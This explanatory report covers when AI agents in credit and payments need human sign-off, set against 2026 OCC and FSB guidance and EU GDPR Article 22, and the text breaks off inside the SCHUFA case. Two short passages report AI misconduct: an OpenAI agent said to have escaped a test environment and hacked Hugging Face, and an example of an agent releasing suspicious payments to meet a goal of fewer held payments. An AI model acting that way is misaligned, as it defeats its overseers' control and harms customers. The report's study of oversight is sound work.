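# AI agents in credit and payments: which decisions need a human sign-off

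## What can an AI agent do in lending and payments, and what does escalation mean?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan a series of steps and carry them out through other systems, rather than only producing an answer. In a bank, these systems hold customers' accounts, loan records and payment instructions. An agent with the right access can do some of the same tasks as employees, such as asking an applicant for a missing payslip, changing an interest rate in the loan ledger or stopping a transfer. Banks and lenders have begun to use such agents, and each must decide which actions an agent may take alone and which need a person's approval.

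The choice is hardest in four kinds of decision. Underwriting means deciding whether to lend and on what terms, and an underwriting exception is a loan that a lender approves even though it breaks the lender's own credit policy. A restructuring changes the terms of an existing debt because the borrower cannot pay as agreed, or may soon be unable to. Mortgage changes include changes to the loan itself and to its conditions, which are the requirements a borrower must meet before the lender pays out an approved mortgage. A payment hold stops a payment while the bank investigates suspected fraud, a possible sanctions match or a data fault.

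### Scores, recommendations and actions

A credit score uses a borrower's past record to estimate how likely they are to fall behind on payments. The score has no effect by itself. A recommendation model uses the score and the applicant's income and existing debts to produce a proposal, such as lending $15,000 over four years at 9%. A person or a fixed program then acts on the proposal or ignores it.

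An agent starts from a goal, such as preparing an application for a decision, and chooses the steps. It might open the file, find that the bank statement is three months old, write to the applicant, read the reply and update the record. If its permissions allow it, it might also approve the loan and pay it out.

Lenders were making credit decisions without human involvement before AI agents existed. Several banks already use AI models to approve or decline applications for credit cards and car loans, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a June consultation draft of guidance from the body that coordinates national financial authorities. In a conventional system, programmers fix the steps in advance, and the system approves applications that score above a threshold and refuses those below it. An agent's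 steps can vary from case to case, which makes it much harder to list in advance everything it might do. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI and Banks*, a trade-press article, distinguishes automation, which speeds up work, from delegation, in which a bank decides which responsibilities to hand to software and under what conditions.

### One loan, from application to repayment

When a self-employed electrician applies for a $300,000 mortgage, the lender first confirms her identity and collects tax returns, bank statements and details of the house. An agent could do nearly all of this, including the tedious work of spotting inconsistencies between documents and asking about them. A mistake at this stage usually leads only to an unnecessary email.

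For the analysis stage, the Financial Stability Board describes a regional bank that built an assistant for small-business lending. The assistant extracts figures from financial documents and drafts the credit proposal, which cut the time to prepare a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. The bank put the accuracy of the extraction at over 80%. That is useful for a first draft but rather poor for a final one, since almost one in five figures could be wrong if the bank measured accuracy figure by figure.

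Somebody then has to decide whether to approve the loan. Suppose the lender's policy caps a borrower's monthly debt payments at 40% of income, and the electrician's come to 42%. An underwriter can refuse her, or grant an exception because she has a large deposit and ten years of steady work. An agent could assemble the case for the exception and leave the decision to the underwriter. If it had permission to write to the loan system, it could also grant the exception itself.

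Approval usually comes with conditions, such as a valuation of the house, proof of insurance and an up-to-date bank statement. An agent could read each document as it arrives and mark the condition as met. Most of this is clerical work, but marking the last condition as met matters much more, because the lender can then send out $300,000.

Servicing continues for years after the pay-out, and an agent might answer questions, move a payment date or watch the account for signs of trouble. Suppose the electrician's work dries up in year four. On a 25-year loan at 6%, she pays about $1,930 a month. Spreading the remaining balance over a new 30-year term would reduce this to about $1,660, but would add roughly $110,000 in interest if she kept the loan to the end. An agent could calculate that offer in a second, but whether it suits her depends on things that may not be in the file, such as whether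 the work is coming back. When she has repaid everything, the lender gives up its claim on the house, a step that an agent could also prepare or carry out.

### One cross-border payment, from instruction to credit

Suppose an importer in Leeds owes a supplier in Vietnam $80,000 and enters the payment instruction in its online banking. Its bank checks that the instruction comes from the customer and that the account holds enough money. It also scores the payment for fraud risk and compares the names with sanctions lists, the official lists of people and organisations that the law restricts dealing with.

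If the two banks hold no accounts with each other, the payment goes through a correspondent bank, which keeps accounts for other banks and moves funds between them. The banks send messages over a network such as Swift, and the money moves as each bank on the route debits one account and credits the next. These banks also run their own checks. The supplier's bank then matches the payment to an account and credits it.

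An agent could repair a payment message that lacks part of an address, or ask the importer for the invoice. If the supplier's name resembles one on a sanctions list, the agent could collect dates of birth, company records and earlier payments, and propose that the match is false. It could also hold or release the payment.

Releasing a payment and holding one carry different risks. The sending bank can cancel a released payment until the money leaves. Once the recipient has withdrawn the funds, recovery depends largely on other people's cooperation. The bank can lift a hold at any time, but the supplier may refuse to ship while it lasts, so an agent that is allowed to hold payments but not release them can still do damage.

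### The limits that banks already set for staff

Banks have long restricted what one employee can commit them to. Delegated authority is the written limit on what a named employee, committee or system may decide for the institution. A junior loan officer might be able to approve loans up to $50,000, and her manager up to $500,000. A careful lender counts the borrower's existing debt towards the limit, so that nobody can get round it by splitting one loan into two.

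Banks have one person enter a payment or a change to an important record and a different person approve it. Bankers call this maker-checker, or the four-eyes principle. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice, and the second person can catch typing errors. Large or unusual loans go to a credit committee, a group of senior lending and risk staff who read a written proposal, question whoever presents it and record a decision.

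Making an agent the maker and keeping a person as the checker works up to a point. A loan officer with a $50,000 limit who handles ten files a day can make at most $500,000 in bad loans daily. An agent could handle thousands of files, so a limit on each loan does little to cap the total. A second agent could check files at that volume, but two agents that run on the same model may misread the same document in the same way, in which case the second provides little independent checking.

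An employee has reason to stay within her authority because she could lose her job, but for an agent, the systems that carry out its instructions have to enforce the limit. JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 letter to the Financial Stability Board, takes roughly this approach. The bank treats agents as operating under delegated authority with a defined scope, and recommends giving each one the least access that its purpose requires. Because an agent's behaviour may take shape only while it runs, the bank also suggests that, for riskier agents, firms check each action against that scope before it takes effect.

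The letter argues against describing agents as "synthetic employees", a phrase from the June draft. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the Board dropped the phrase from its final guidance on 15 October 2026. Dropping it seems right because, although staff controls are a good source of ideas for agents, some work only because employees have something to lose.

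### Escalation, and two ways of keeping a person involved

Escalation means passing a proposed action to a person who can approve, change or refuse it. A sign-off is that person's recorded approval, and the action cannot go ahead without it. An automatic email telling an officer that a loan has been paid out is neither, because the officer can no longer refuse it.

For escalation to work, the agent must stop before the action takes effect and send its proposal and the evidence to someone whose delegated authority covers the decision. The bank must also decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. A loan exception can wait until Monday, but a payment held over the weekend keeps the customer's money frozen until then.

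Human oversight has two common forms. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person approves each action before it takes effect. The Financial Stability Board's example is the approval of a health-insurance claim, where accuracy matters more than speed. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. The Board's example is a chatbot that handles routine questions and alerts staff when a customer sounds frustrated.

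Supervising sophisticated systems closely and simple ones lightly gets many cases wrong, because a simple system can also make serious mistakes. For example, an agent might only compare a payee's date of birth with the one on a sanctions list and release the payment if they differ. If the date in the bank's record is wrong, the $80,000 may go to someone the bank must not pay, and the bank may not get it back. A human-in-the-loop makes sense for this agent, at least until the bank has good evidence about the error rate.

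The Board's draft describes a much more sophisticated system at a regional bank, where machine-learning models look for early signs of cash-flow trouble among small-business borrowers. In 2022 the models flagged over 95% of the loans that went bad, at least three months before the borrowers had difficulty paying. Suppose an agent used these alerts to book calls between borrowers and their relationship managers. A false alarm would lead to a short, unnecessary call, and a supervisor who saw too many of them could scale the agent back or switch it off, so a human-on-the-loop would be enough. If the agent used the same alerts to cut credit lines, a false alarm could leave a healthy business unable to pay its staff. The case study gives no count of false alarms, an omission that matters much more for cutting credit lines than for booking calls. The two uses rely on the same model but differ in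 how much harm a mistake does and how easily the bank can undo it.

JPMorgan Chase takes a similar approach to what it calls escalation boundaries, the points at which an agent should stop, seek confirmation or defer to a person. It says a firm should set them based on an action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and effect on outsiders. Some actions would be off limits, and others would need approval from one or two people. The bank adds that human review has practical limits, particularly where several agents work together, and that firms also need automatic controls.

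Watching also has a weakness, because it helps only if the supervisor can act in time. A supervisor who sees a bad payment a minute after it has settled can investigate it but is too late to stop it.

A bank can also require sign-off on the rules an agent writes rather than on each transaction. One large international bank in the Board's draft runs an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and writes rules to detect them. The bank's fraud analysts approve every new rule before it is applied to card payments. This puts a human in the loop for the rules, but there may be no human involved in handling the payments they catch. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by over 20% in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year compared with the same period in 2025, but the bank was also running other defences, so the comparison doesn't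 show how much of the fall was due to the agent.

### How far adoption has gone

The most quoted figure comes from *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in which 52% of responding financial firms said they were actively adopting agentic AI. That total includes 29% that were running pilots and 23% that had gone further. The rate was 57% among fintechs, the newer technology-led firms, and 45% among traditional institutions. When the Financial Stability Board published its draft in June, a Reuters report in TechCentral (2026) cited the 52% figure and listed fraud detection, customer service and back-office functions as areas where firms already used agents.

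This number groups firms by stage of adoption, not by what their agents may do, so a firm whose agent tests software counts the same as one whose agent releases payments. The survey also found that 54% of firms were at least piloting AI for credit-risk modelling and 57% for fraud detection. Those shares cover AI of every kind, including ordinary scoring models, so they cannot be combined with the agentic figure to work out how common lending agents are.

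The sample also has limits. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance collected voluntary responses between October 2025 and January 2026 and relied on firms' own assessments. Of the 352 firms, 129 had fewer than 50 employees and only 19 had more than 50,000, so the biggest banks have little effect on the percentages. The Centre warns that firms more interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. But the responses are now at least nine months old, and adoption has probably grown since then.

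It found that 55% of the firms, which are closer to these systems, ranked loss of human oversight among the top risks, compared with 42% of the regulators who took part.

The Financial Stability Board observes that banks have moved quickly on AI in operations and risk management, and more carefully where it would make core financial decisions in the front office, which deals with customers and markets. The published examples from lending fit this pattern. McKinsey's *The future is agentic* describes an institution where a group of agents drafts the financial-risk analysis of corporate borrowers and flags missing information or policy breaches. A credit officer must review the draft, and edit it where necessary, before it becomes final. McKinsey reports that the time per analysis fell by half, but it advises banks on such projects and has reason to present them well. In an accompanying interview,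 Marcus Chromik, Deutsche Bank's chief risk officer, also says the first uses of agents are in drafting, and calls it "early days". McKinsey does expect agents to make instant decisions on simple, low-risk credit, with officers stepping in on some moderate cases and the riskiest work staying mostly manual.

None of this evidence shows what share of institutions let an agent approve an exception, change the terms of a debt or release a payment without human sign-off. JPMorgan Chase has described its controls publicly in more detail than most banks. It called them a framework "we are building today to support more advanced agentic AI capabilities in the future", and its letter does not name any lending or payment decision that an agent at the bank now makes alone.

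## What do financial supervisors expect?

Financial supervisors are the public bodies that license and inspect banks. A common theme of their 2026 guidance is that human oversight of an AI agent should increase with the harm the agent could do. The American and international texts let each bank decide which loans, debts and payments need a person's approval. The OCC, an American regulator, is more specific about what makes that approval useful.

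These texts are guidance, so a bank can depart from them without breaking the law. But supervisors send examiners to visit banks, read their records and question their staff, so a bank has good reason to care what the examiners will look for.

### The US model-risk guidance leaves agents out

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the 2011 US guidance on model risk. Model risk is the risk that a credit score or other model is wrong or that staff misuse it. The OCC announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026), its Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve calls the same new guidance SR 26-2.

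The agencies define a model as a complex method, such as a credit score, that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. A bank that follows the guidance checks that the reasoning behind the score is sound and compares the score's predictions with what borrowers later did. If the score predicted that 3% of a group would default and 9% did, the bank would need to find out why.

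The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because both are new and changing quickly. When the electrician applies for her mortgage, the guidance therefore covers her credit score but not an agent that reads her tax returns and proposes an exception. The agencies also excluded software that follows fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. A program that releases every payment under $1,000 to an existing payee would fall outside the guidance, even though it could move a great deal of money in a day.

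Banks still have to control what the guidance leaves out. Cutover's *What SR 26-2 means for banks deploying agentic AI*, a software vendor's blog post, quotes a passage in which the regulators tell banks to choose those controls through their own risk management and governance. Cutover concludes that the principles of the guidance still apply to agents, but the passage applies them only to traditional models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. A bank may well want to apply them to agents anyway, since it is a good idea to compare an agent's proposals with what later happened.

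The regulators expect their guidance on ordinary models to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. They also said they would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. In the meantime, banks had to use general guidance on technology, security and suppliers to work out when an agent should wait for human sign-off.

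### The OCC's framework for its examiners

The OCC addressed agents directly on 4 November 2026, when it published a framework for its examiners and a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, US federal agencies now call AI "super intelligence", so the framework also covers ordinary systems. It is the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The OCC used AI to help prepare the document, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

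The OCC's framework for bank examiners creates no new requirements. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess their own AI. It also wants examiners to adapt their work to the size and complexity of each community bank. Mayer Brown notes that the wording is mostly permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

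The OCC groups sixteen components, such as privacy, cybersecurity and testing, under six pillars. Suppose a bank runs an agent that looks at payments stopped for suspected fraud and releases the ones it considers genuine. An examiner could use the pillars to ask the following questions:

- **Purpose:** Which payments may the agent release, and which systems can it open?
- **Risk:** What happens if it releases a payment to a thief?
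- **Control:** What prevents it from releasing payments outside its limits?
- **Oversight:** Who monitors the agent, and who is accountable for its use?
- **Resilience:** How would the bank notice that the agent had gone wrong, stop it and carry on processing payments?
- **Assurance:** What evidence does the bank have that these controls still work?

The main principle is that controls can become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. The OCC also advises against judging risk by technical sophistication, since a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

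Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the factors that a bank might consider for each use. They include how serious and reversible a decision is, how much the agent does by itself, how sensitive its data is, what its permissions allow and whether anyone can explain its output. The OCC also gives four example tiers of risk, which Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) sets out with sample uses:

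| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Acts directly, with some or full autonomy; hard to reverse; large effect on customers or finances | Autonomous payment agent; real-time credit decisions; release of fraud holds |
| High | Acts directly or strongly influences a decision; a person monitors it | AI-assisted underwriting; messages that an agent sends to customers; handling of money-laundering alerts |
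| Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible | Summaries of documents for credit memos |
| Low | Takes no direct action and sees no customer or financial data | General questions from employees |

The same AI model could fall into three of these tiers. If it summarises the electrician's bank statements for a credit memo, the risk is moderate. If it helps an underwriter decide whether to lend to her, that resembles AI-assisted underwriting, which is in the high tier. If it approves her application in real time, the use is critical. A bank that buys one agent for several departments would therefore be mistaken to classify the product once and apply the result everywhere.

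Crowell & Moring's table of examples includes releasing a fraud hold but not placing one, and it omits restructurings and mortgage conditions. A bank would have to classify these using the general factors. For instance, marking the last condition on a mortgage as met probably belongs near the top if doing so automatically triggers the pay-out.

A critical rating doesn't automatically require sign-off either. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the OCC prescribes no scoring formula and assigns no fixed controls to the tiers. A bank could therefore rate a payment agent critical and still let it act alone, provided the bank could defend its other restrictions, such as a short list of approved payees, a low daily limit and a supervisor who can stop the agent before the money leaves.

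### What makes a person's approval count

The OCC distinguishes human-in-the-loop from human-on-the-loop oversight much as the Financial Stability Board does, and specifies that a person on the loop needs both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. According to Morrison Foerster, the choice can depend on consequences, autonomy, reversibility and the number of actions the system handles.

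Greenberg Traurig says a reviewer may need expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject, change, pause or stop an action. All four matter when an agent proposes the exception for the electrician, whose debt payments are slightly above the lender's cap.

The underwriter needs enough expertise to judge a self-employed person's income, which can vary a lot from year to year. She also needs the tax returns themselves. If she sees only the agent's summary, she can check whether the proposal follows from it but will miss any figure the agent misread.

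A reviewer's capacity depends mostly on time. Someone who has to approve 400 proposals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. That might be enough to confirm that an insurance certificate names the right house, but it is far too little to decide whether a borrower with irregular income can afford a mortgage. Greenberg Traurig notes that high volumes of approvals may weaken oversight, as may monitoring that leaves too little time to act.

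Someone with the right job title can still lack authority. If an underwriter can approve an exception herself but needs her manager's permission to refuse one, she has a strong incentive to approve. The bank can fix this fairly simply by making refusal at least as easy as approval.

Crowell & Moring quote the OCC as calling a human role that has lost its substance "a nominal click". The OCC's conditions rule out arrangements in which a reviewer has almost no chance of catching mistakes, but they don't establish whether reviewers who have time and authority actually catch them.

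Human oversight also affects the risk tier, because the OCC lets a bank classify a use partly by how much oversight a person provides. The moderate tier assumes that a person must approve, so a bank could move an underwriting agent down to that tier by adding a reviewer. That seems fair if the reviewer refuses bad loans. But if she approves everything, the agent is in effect making the decision, and the bank has relaxed its other controls because of a check that does nothing. Crowell & Moring suggest that banks may need to show evidence of this oversight, and that records of approvals and interventions can help.

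Suppose an agent proposes to release 200 held payments an hour and the fraud team can properly examine only 50. Having the same analysts approve all 200 would clearly fail the OCC's test. The bank could instead hire more analysts, slow the agent down to 50 payments an hour, or let it release some low-risk payments without human approval. Hiring costs money, and slowing the agent delays customers. Letting the agent release some payments itself avoids both problems but requires good evidence about which payments are low-risk.

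### What human approval cannot cover

Approval only works for actions that reach a reviewer, so the OCC also looks at the limits on what an agent may do. Morrison Foerster describes a written record, made before deployment and after any material change, of the agent's purpose, who can start it, the data and systems it can use, the actions it can take, and when it may need human review or suspension.

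According to Crowell & Moring, the OCC says that activity outside an agent's approved purpose "may be treated as a control failure" even when the result appears reasonable. Suppose a bank lets an agent collect mortgage documents, and the agent also marks a valuation as satisfactory. Even if the valuation is good, the bank has a problem, because the agent made a decision it wasn't authorized to make and the next valuation could be wrong. To detect this, the bank needs logs of the agent's actions that it can compare with the agent's permissions.

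Greenberg Traurig lists several controls that the framework points to besides restricting an agent's access. Rate limits cap how many actions an agent can take in a given time. A circuit breaker automatically stops a system when a measure such as the number of failed payments crosses a set limit. A kill switch lets a person turn the agent off. The OCC also wants examiners to consider systems that keep running while doing the wrong thing, which are easy to miss because a bank's usual alarms go off when a system fails completely.

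Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC mentions false statements by AI to customers about fees, rates, account status or policies. An agent that tells 3,000 borrowers that their new rate is 5.9% when it is 6.9% would create a large problem even if no system went down. The OCC suggests limiting what an agent can tell customers automatically and requiring verification where the effect is greater. If a mistake gets through, the bank may need to find everyone affected, assess the harm to each and have someone independent confirm that it has put things right.

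A bank may also have to deal with agents belonging to its customers or to other companies. It can't supervise these in the same way because it doesn't control their instructions or software. According to Crowell & Moring, banks should work out how to identify such agents, determine the extent of their authority, limit their transactions and revoke their access. The records can also help show whether a customer authorised a payment. A bank employee's approval of a payment from a customer's agent doesn't establish this, because it confirms only that the bank was willing to send the money.

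### The Financial Stability Board asks for triggers

The Financial Stability Board's guidance extends beyond the United States but has even less legal force. The board described the twelve practices in its June draft as a menu for all types of financial institutions. It said it did not intend to set an international standard, and that following the practices would not excuse a firm from local law. Large, complex and highly connected institutions may need more robust versions, while a small lender could adapt the practices or use only the relevant ones.

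The draft called for human oversight that suits each use of AI. The Board strengthened its recommendations on agents in the final guidance in October. According to CNA, it now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

A trigger is a condition that makes the agent stop. For a payment agent, the bank might choose a payment above $20,000, a payee the customer has never paid, or a name that resembles one on a sanctions list. For a lending agent, it might choose any breach of credit policy. An instruction to consult a person about "important" cases would be a poor trigger, because the agent would have to decide what is important.

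InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek trade-press report, says that the Financial Stability Board (FSB) ties the intensity of oversight to the materiality and risk of the use and to the AI's autonomy, complexity and explainability. Explainability affects how much work a review takes. If an agent proposes cutting a shop's credit line and cites three missed payments, a reviewer can check them in a minute. If nobody can trace the reason, the reviewer has to investigate the shop herself or trust the agent, so the bank may need to allow more time for each case or choose a system that is easier to explain.

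The Board has replaced the phrase "synthetic employees" with a warning that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. For example, an agent told to reduce the number of held payments might release suspicious ones. The Board also observes that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gains new tools or receives new prompts (quoted in PYMNTS, *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation*, 2026).

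A bank therefore has to keep reviewing its triggers. Suppose an agent can only draft payment instructions in January, and in March the bank connects it to the system that sends them. The $20,000 trigger may have been harmless while a person sent every payment, but now the agent can send $19,000 with nobody involved. A bank that follows the OCC's suggestion to reassess a use after a material change would catch this, provided somebody recognises the new connection as material.

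CNA also links the Board's work to policymakers' concerns about AI systems that circumvent safeguards, including the July incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident did not involve bank lending or payments, but it gives banks another reason to have the payment system enforce the triggers rather than rely on the agent to stop.

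The Board accepts that human approval has drawbacks. PYMNTS reports that the Board also wants firms to recognise the risks of not adopting AI, such as becoming less competitive and less able to detect cyber threats. If every fraud alert has to wait for a person, a thief may empty an account before anyone reviews the alert.

The final guidance may matter more than its legal status suggests. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, argued that the practices combine expectations already emerging among major regulators and are likely to influence supervision. This prediction seems plausible given the Board's coordinating role, but it is not evidence that any examiner had changed their approach.

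The Financial Stability Board's draft cites publications by authorities in Singapore, Hong Kong, Japan, Switzerland and Canada as examples of guidance that stresses strong governance, clear accountability and sound risk management, especially for high-risk uses. The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued its Guidelines on AI Risk Management on 7 October 2026, and they take effect a year later.

### Who is accountable when an agent acts

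Both the OCC and the Financial Stability Board make people senior to the reviewer responsible for choosing the agent, setting its permissions and deciding how many proposals the reviewer must check each day, so signing off on a proposal doesn't make the reviewer responsible for the whole system.

Under the Financial Stability Board's guidance, an institution's board and senior management set the overall approach to AI and make sure its use fits the institution's strategy and risk appetite (the amount of risk it is willing to take). The OCC doesn't require a separate risk appetite for AI, but Morrison Foerster notes that a board may set one. The law firm also describes named executives and owners for individual uses, a complete inventory of those uses, and people with authority to approve a system at important stages of its life.

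For a payment agent, the directors might decide how much fraud loss the bank can tolerate and which kinds of payment no agent may release. The head of payments would answer for the agent as a whole, and a manager below her would be responsible for its daily limits and triggers. An analyst would approve individual payments. If the analyst approves a bad payment because she had only 20 seconds to review it, much of the fault lies with whoever set that limit.

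The directors can do this only if they receive useful information. Morrison Foerster lists incidents, exceptions to controls and compensation to customers among the things internal reports may cover. Reports of average performance would not be enough, because an agent that handles 99.9% of payments correctly still gets 100 wrong a day if it processes 100,000. The directors would want to know whether those were spelling mistakes in an address or transfers to the wrong company. The OCC similarly suggests that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance.

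A bank that buys an agent from another company generally remains responsible for it. Greenberg Traurig explains that this holds even when the supplier builds the product on an AI model from a company with which the bank has no contract. That company could change the model overnight and alter which cases the agent sends to a person. To keep its triggers for human review reliable, the bank therefore needs notice of such changes and the right to test them.

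### What an examiner can do about weak oversight

The OCC's framework is not enforceable, but examiners may refer to it in upcoming examinations, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). Other rules determine the consequences if examiners find a weakness.

The usual formal finding is a "matter requiring attention", which tells a bank's management that it must correct a problem. On 2 November 2026, two days before the framework appeared, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation brought into effect a standard for issuing these findings. According to Crowell & Moring, examiners must identify either an actual violation of a banking-related law or regulation, or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for material financial risk. A departure from the framework is not enough, and neither is the possibility of a future violation.

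An examiner could tell the bank that giving the reviewer 72 seconds for each loan exception looks like poor oversight. To make it a formal finding, she would have to show that the practice either broke a law or was both imprudent and met the criteria for material financial risk. She might be able to do this before any loan went bad if the loans were large enough. If the exceptions were a tiny part of the bank's lending, she probably couldn't, even if the review was worthless.

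Existing rules on fair lending, consumer protection, money laundering and payments still bind the bank, whether a person or an agent makes the decision. Any legal right a customer has to human review also applies regardless of the OCC's tiers. A bank can't excuse an unlawful refusal by showing that its reviewer met all four of the OCC's conditions.

Banks that the OCC does not supervise face similar questions. Crowell & Moring note that the Federal Reserve has separately addressed how its examiners approach formal findings, and that the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released its own AI framework in September. They also cite an October Reuters report that all three federal banking agencies were asking banks about their AI controls.

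### Principles or fixed limits?

The American regulators and the Financial Stability Board have avoided setting fixed dollar thresholds for human sign-off, such as requiring a person to approve every payment above $10,000 and every loan above $50,000. There are good arguments for avoiding them.

The April guidance gives one reason not to set a single dollar limit for human sign-off, which is that a practice that works well at one bank may be inappropriate at another with different risks. A $10,000 limit would send almost every payment at a bank for large companies to a reviewer but leave most payments at a consumer bank unreviewed. The amount is also a crude measure of risk. An $80,000 payment to a supplier that an importer has paid every month for ten years may be safer than a $9,000 payment to an account opened yesterday. Thieves would soon learn to stay below the limit. The technology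 also changes quickly, and the OCC calls its framework a living document that it expects to update.

But fixed limits have the advantage that they don't depend on the bank's opinion of its own agent. A bank that has spent heavily on an agent has an incentive to conclude that few of the agent's actions need review. A legal limit would stop the largest mistakes even if the bank's risk assessment was far too optimistic, and an examiner could check compliance in an afternoon.

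Banks' more practical complaint about principles is that they can't tell in advance what will satisfy an examiner. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article about the April guidance, objected that regulators had left bankers to sort out many concerns about agents. It cited a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That figure covers lawsuits of every kind, so it is weak evidence of how often a bank's agent leads to a lawsuit, but it helps explain why bankers would like clearer instructions.

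The OCC's framework addresses only part of this complaint. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* points out that the framework adds no new requirements while financial institutions want more clarity. A bank now knows that its reviewers need enough capacity, but not whether three minutes for each exception is enough, and two examiners using their own judgement could disagree.

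The framework's status adds to the confusion because the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, but its examiners may use it to assess them. Greenberg Traurig advises banks to consider whether their controls address the framework's themes, and Skadden gave similar advice about the Financial Stability Board's draft. Law firms sell this kind of advice, so they have some reason to encourage caution, but banks still have good reason to consult a published list of what their examiners may ask about.

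The complaint seems strongest for small lenders. A large bank can hire specialists to test different triggers and explain the results to its examiners. A small lender may have to accept whatever limits its supplier suggests, or keep agents away from decisions the agents could handle well. For all banks, the new standard for formal findings reduces the consequences of guessing wrong, since a reasonable choice that differs from the OCC's examples isn't enough to justify a finding. The standard also reduces the pressure on a bank whose reviewers approve everything.

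Banks may still set fixed limits when a supervisor's guidance is written as principles. By requesting clear triggers, the Financial Stability Board is in effect asking each firm to write its own. This seems better than a single national figure, as long as examiners are willing to challenge a bank that sets its limits too high. Examiners could also help banks choose limits by publishing anonymous examples of arrangements they found adequate or inadequate.

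The three main texts compare as follows:

| Text | Legal force | When a person should approve | Test of good oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model-risk guidance, April 2026 | Not enforceable; no criticism for non-compliance | No trigger for agents, which are out of scope | None for agents; banks rely on their own governance |
| OCC examiner framework, November 2026 | Not enforceable; examiners may use it | Banks may define the circumstances; higher consequences may justify more direct oversight | Reviewer has the expertise, information, capacity and authority to stop an action |
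| Financial Stability Board guidance, October 2026 | Not binding; may influence national supervisors | Firms set clear, risk-based triggers | Oversight fits the use's materiality and risk, and the AI's autonomy, complexity and explainability |

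## When does the law give a borrower the right to a human decision?

Supervisors mostly let banks decide when a person must approve a decision, but the law may give the borrower a right to human involvement. In the European Union, a consumer who is refused a loan after an automated assessment can usually ask for a person to review the decision. The UK gives a similar right when no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. US federal law entitles borrowers to the reasons for a refusal but gives them no general right to a human reviewer.

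None of these laws requires a person to approve every loan before the lender grants it. They mostly provide for review afterwards, which costs the lender much less but happens only if the borrower asks for it.

### The EU's rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

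The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats Article 22 as a prohibition, even though it reads like a right that a borrower has to claim. Under the court's 2023 judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen*, better known as SCHUFA, a lender can break the rule even if the borrower never objects.

Despite the prohibition, a lender may use a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the borrower, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the borrower has given explicit consent. In each case, the lender doesn't need human approval before the decision, but the borrower must at least be able to obtain human intervention afterwards, give her point of view and contest the decision.

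The contract exception suits lenders best, but it is unclear how strictly "necessary" should be read. A lender that promises an answer in a minute, at any hour, can argue that only software could do that. The argument is weaker for a mortgage lender that takes three weeks to decide. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary even if a person could have made it. This would resolve the question in lenders' favour, but borrowers would keep the right to human intervention afterwards.

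Article 22 protects individuals, not companies, and covers approvals as well as refusals. Approving a loan creates a contract, which is a legal effect, so an agent that approves loans without human involvement also needs an exception. The article could also cover decisions other than new lending, such as when an agent rejects a borrower's request for lower payments or holds a tenant's rent payment long enough to put her home at risk. The preamble accepts automated decisions that the law expressly authorises for monitoring fraud, but the bank would have to point to such a law or use another exception.

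### How a credit score became a decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

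If SCHUFA was right, its score was only a step towards someone else's decision, so Article 22 didn't apply to it. A German court asked the CJEU whether this was correct, and the CJEU examined the three conditions in Article 22.

The first condition is that there must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The second condition, that the decision rests solely on automated processing, was easily met because SCHUFA's software produced the score.

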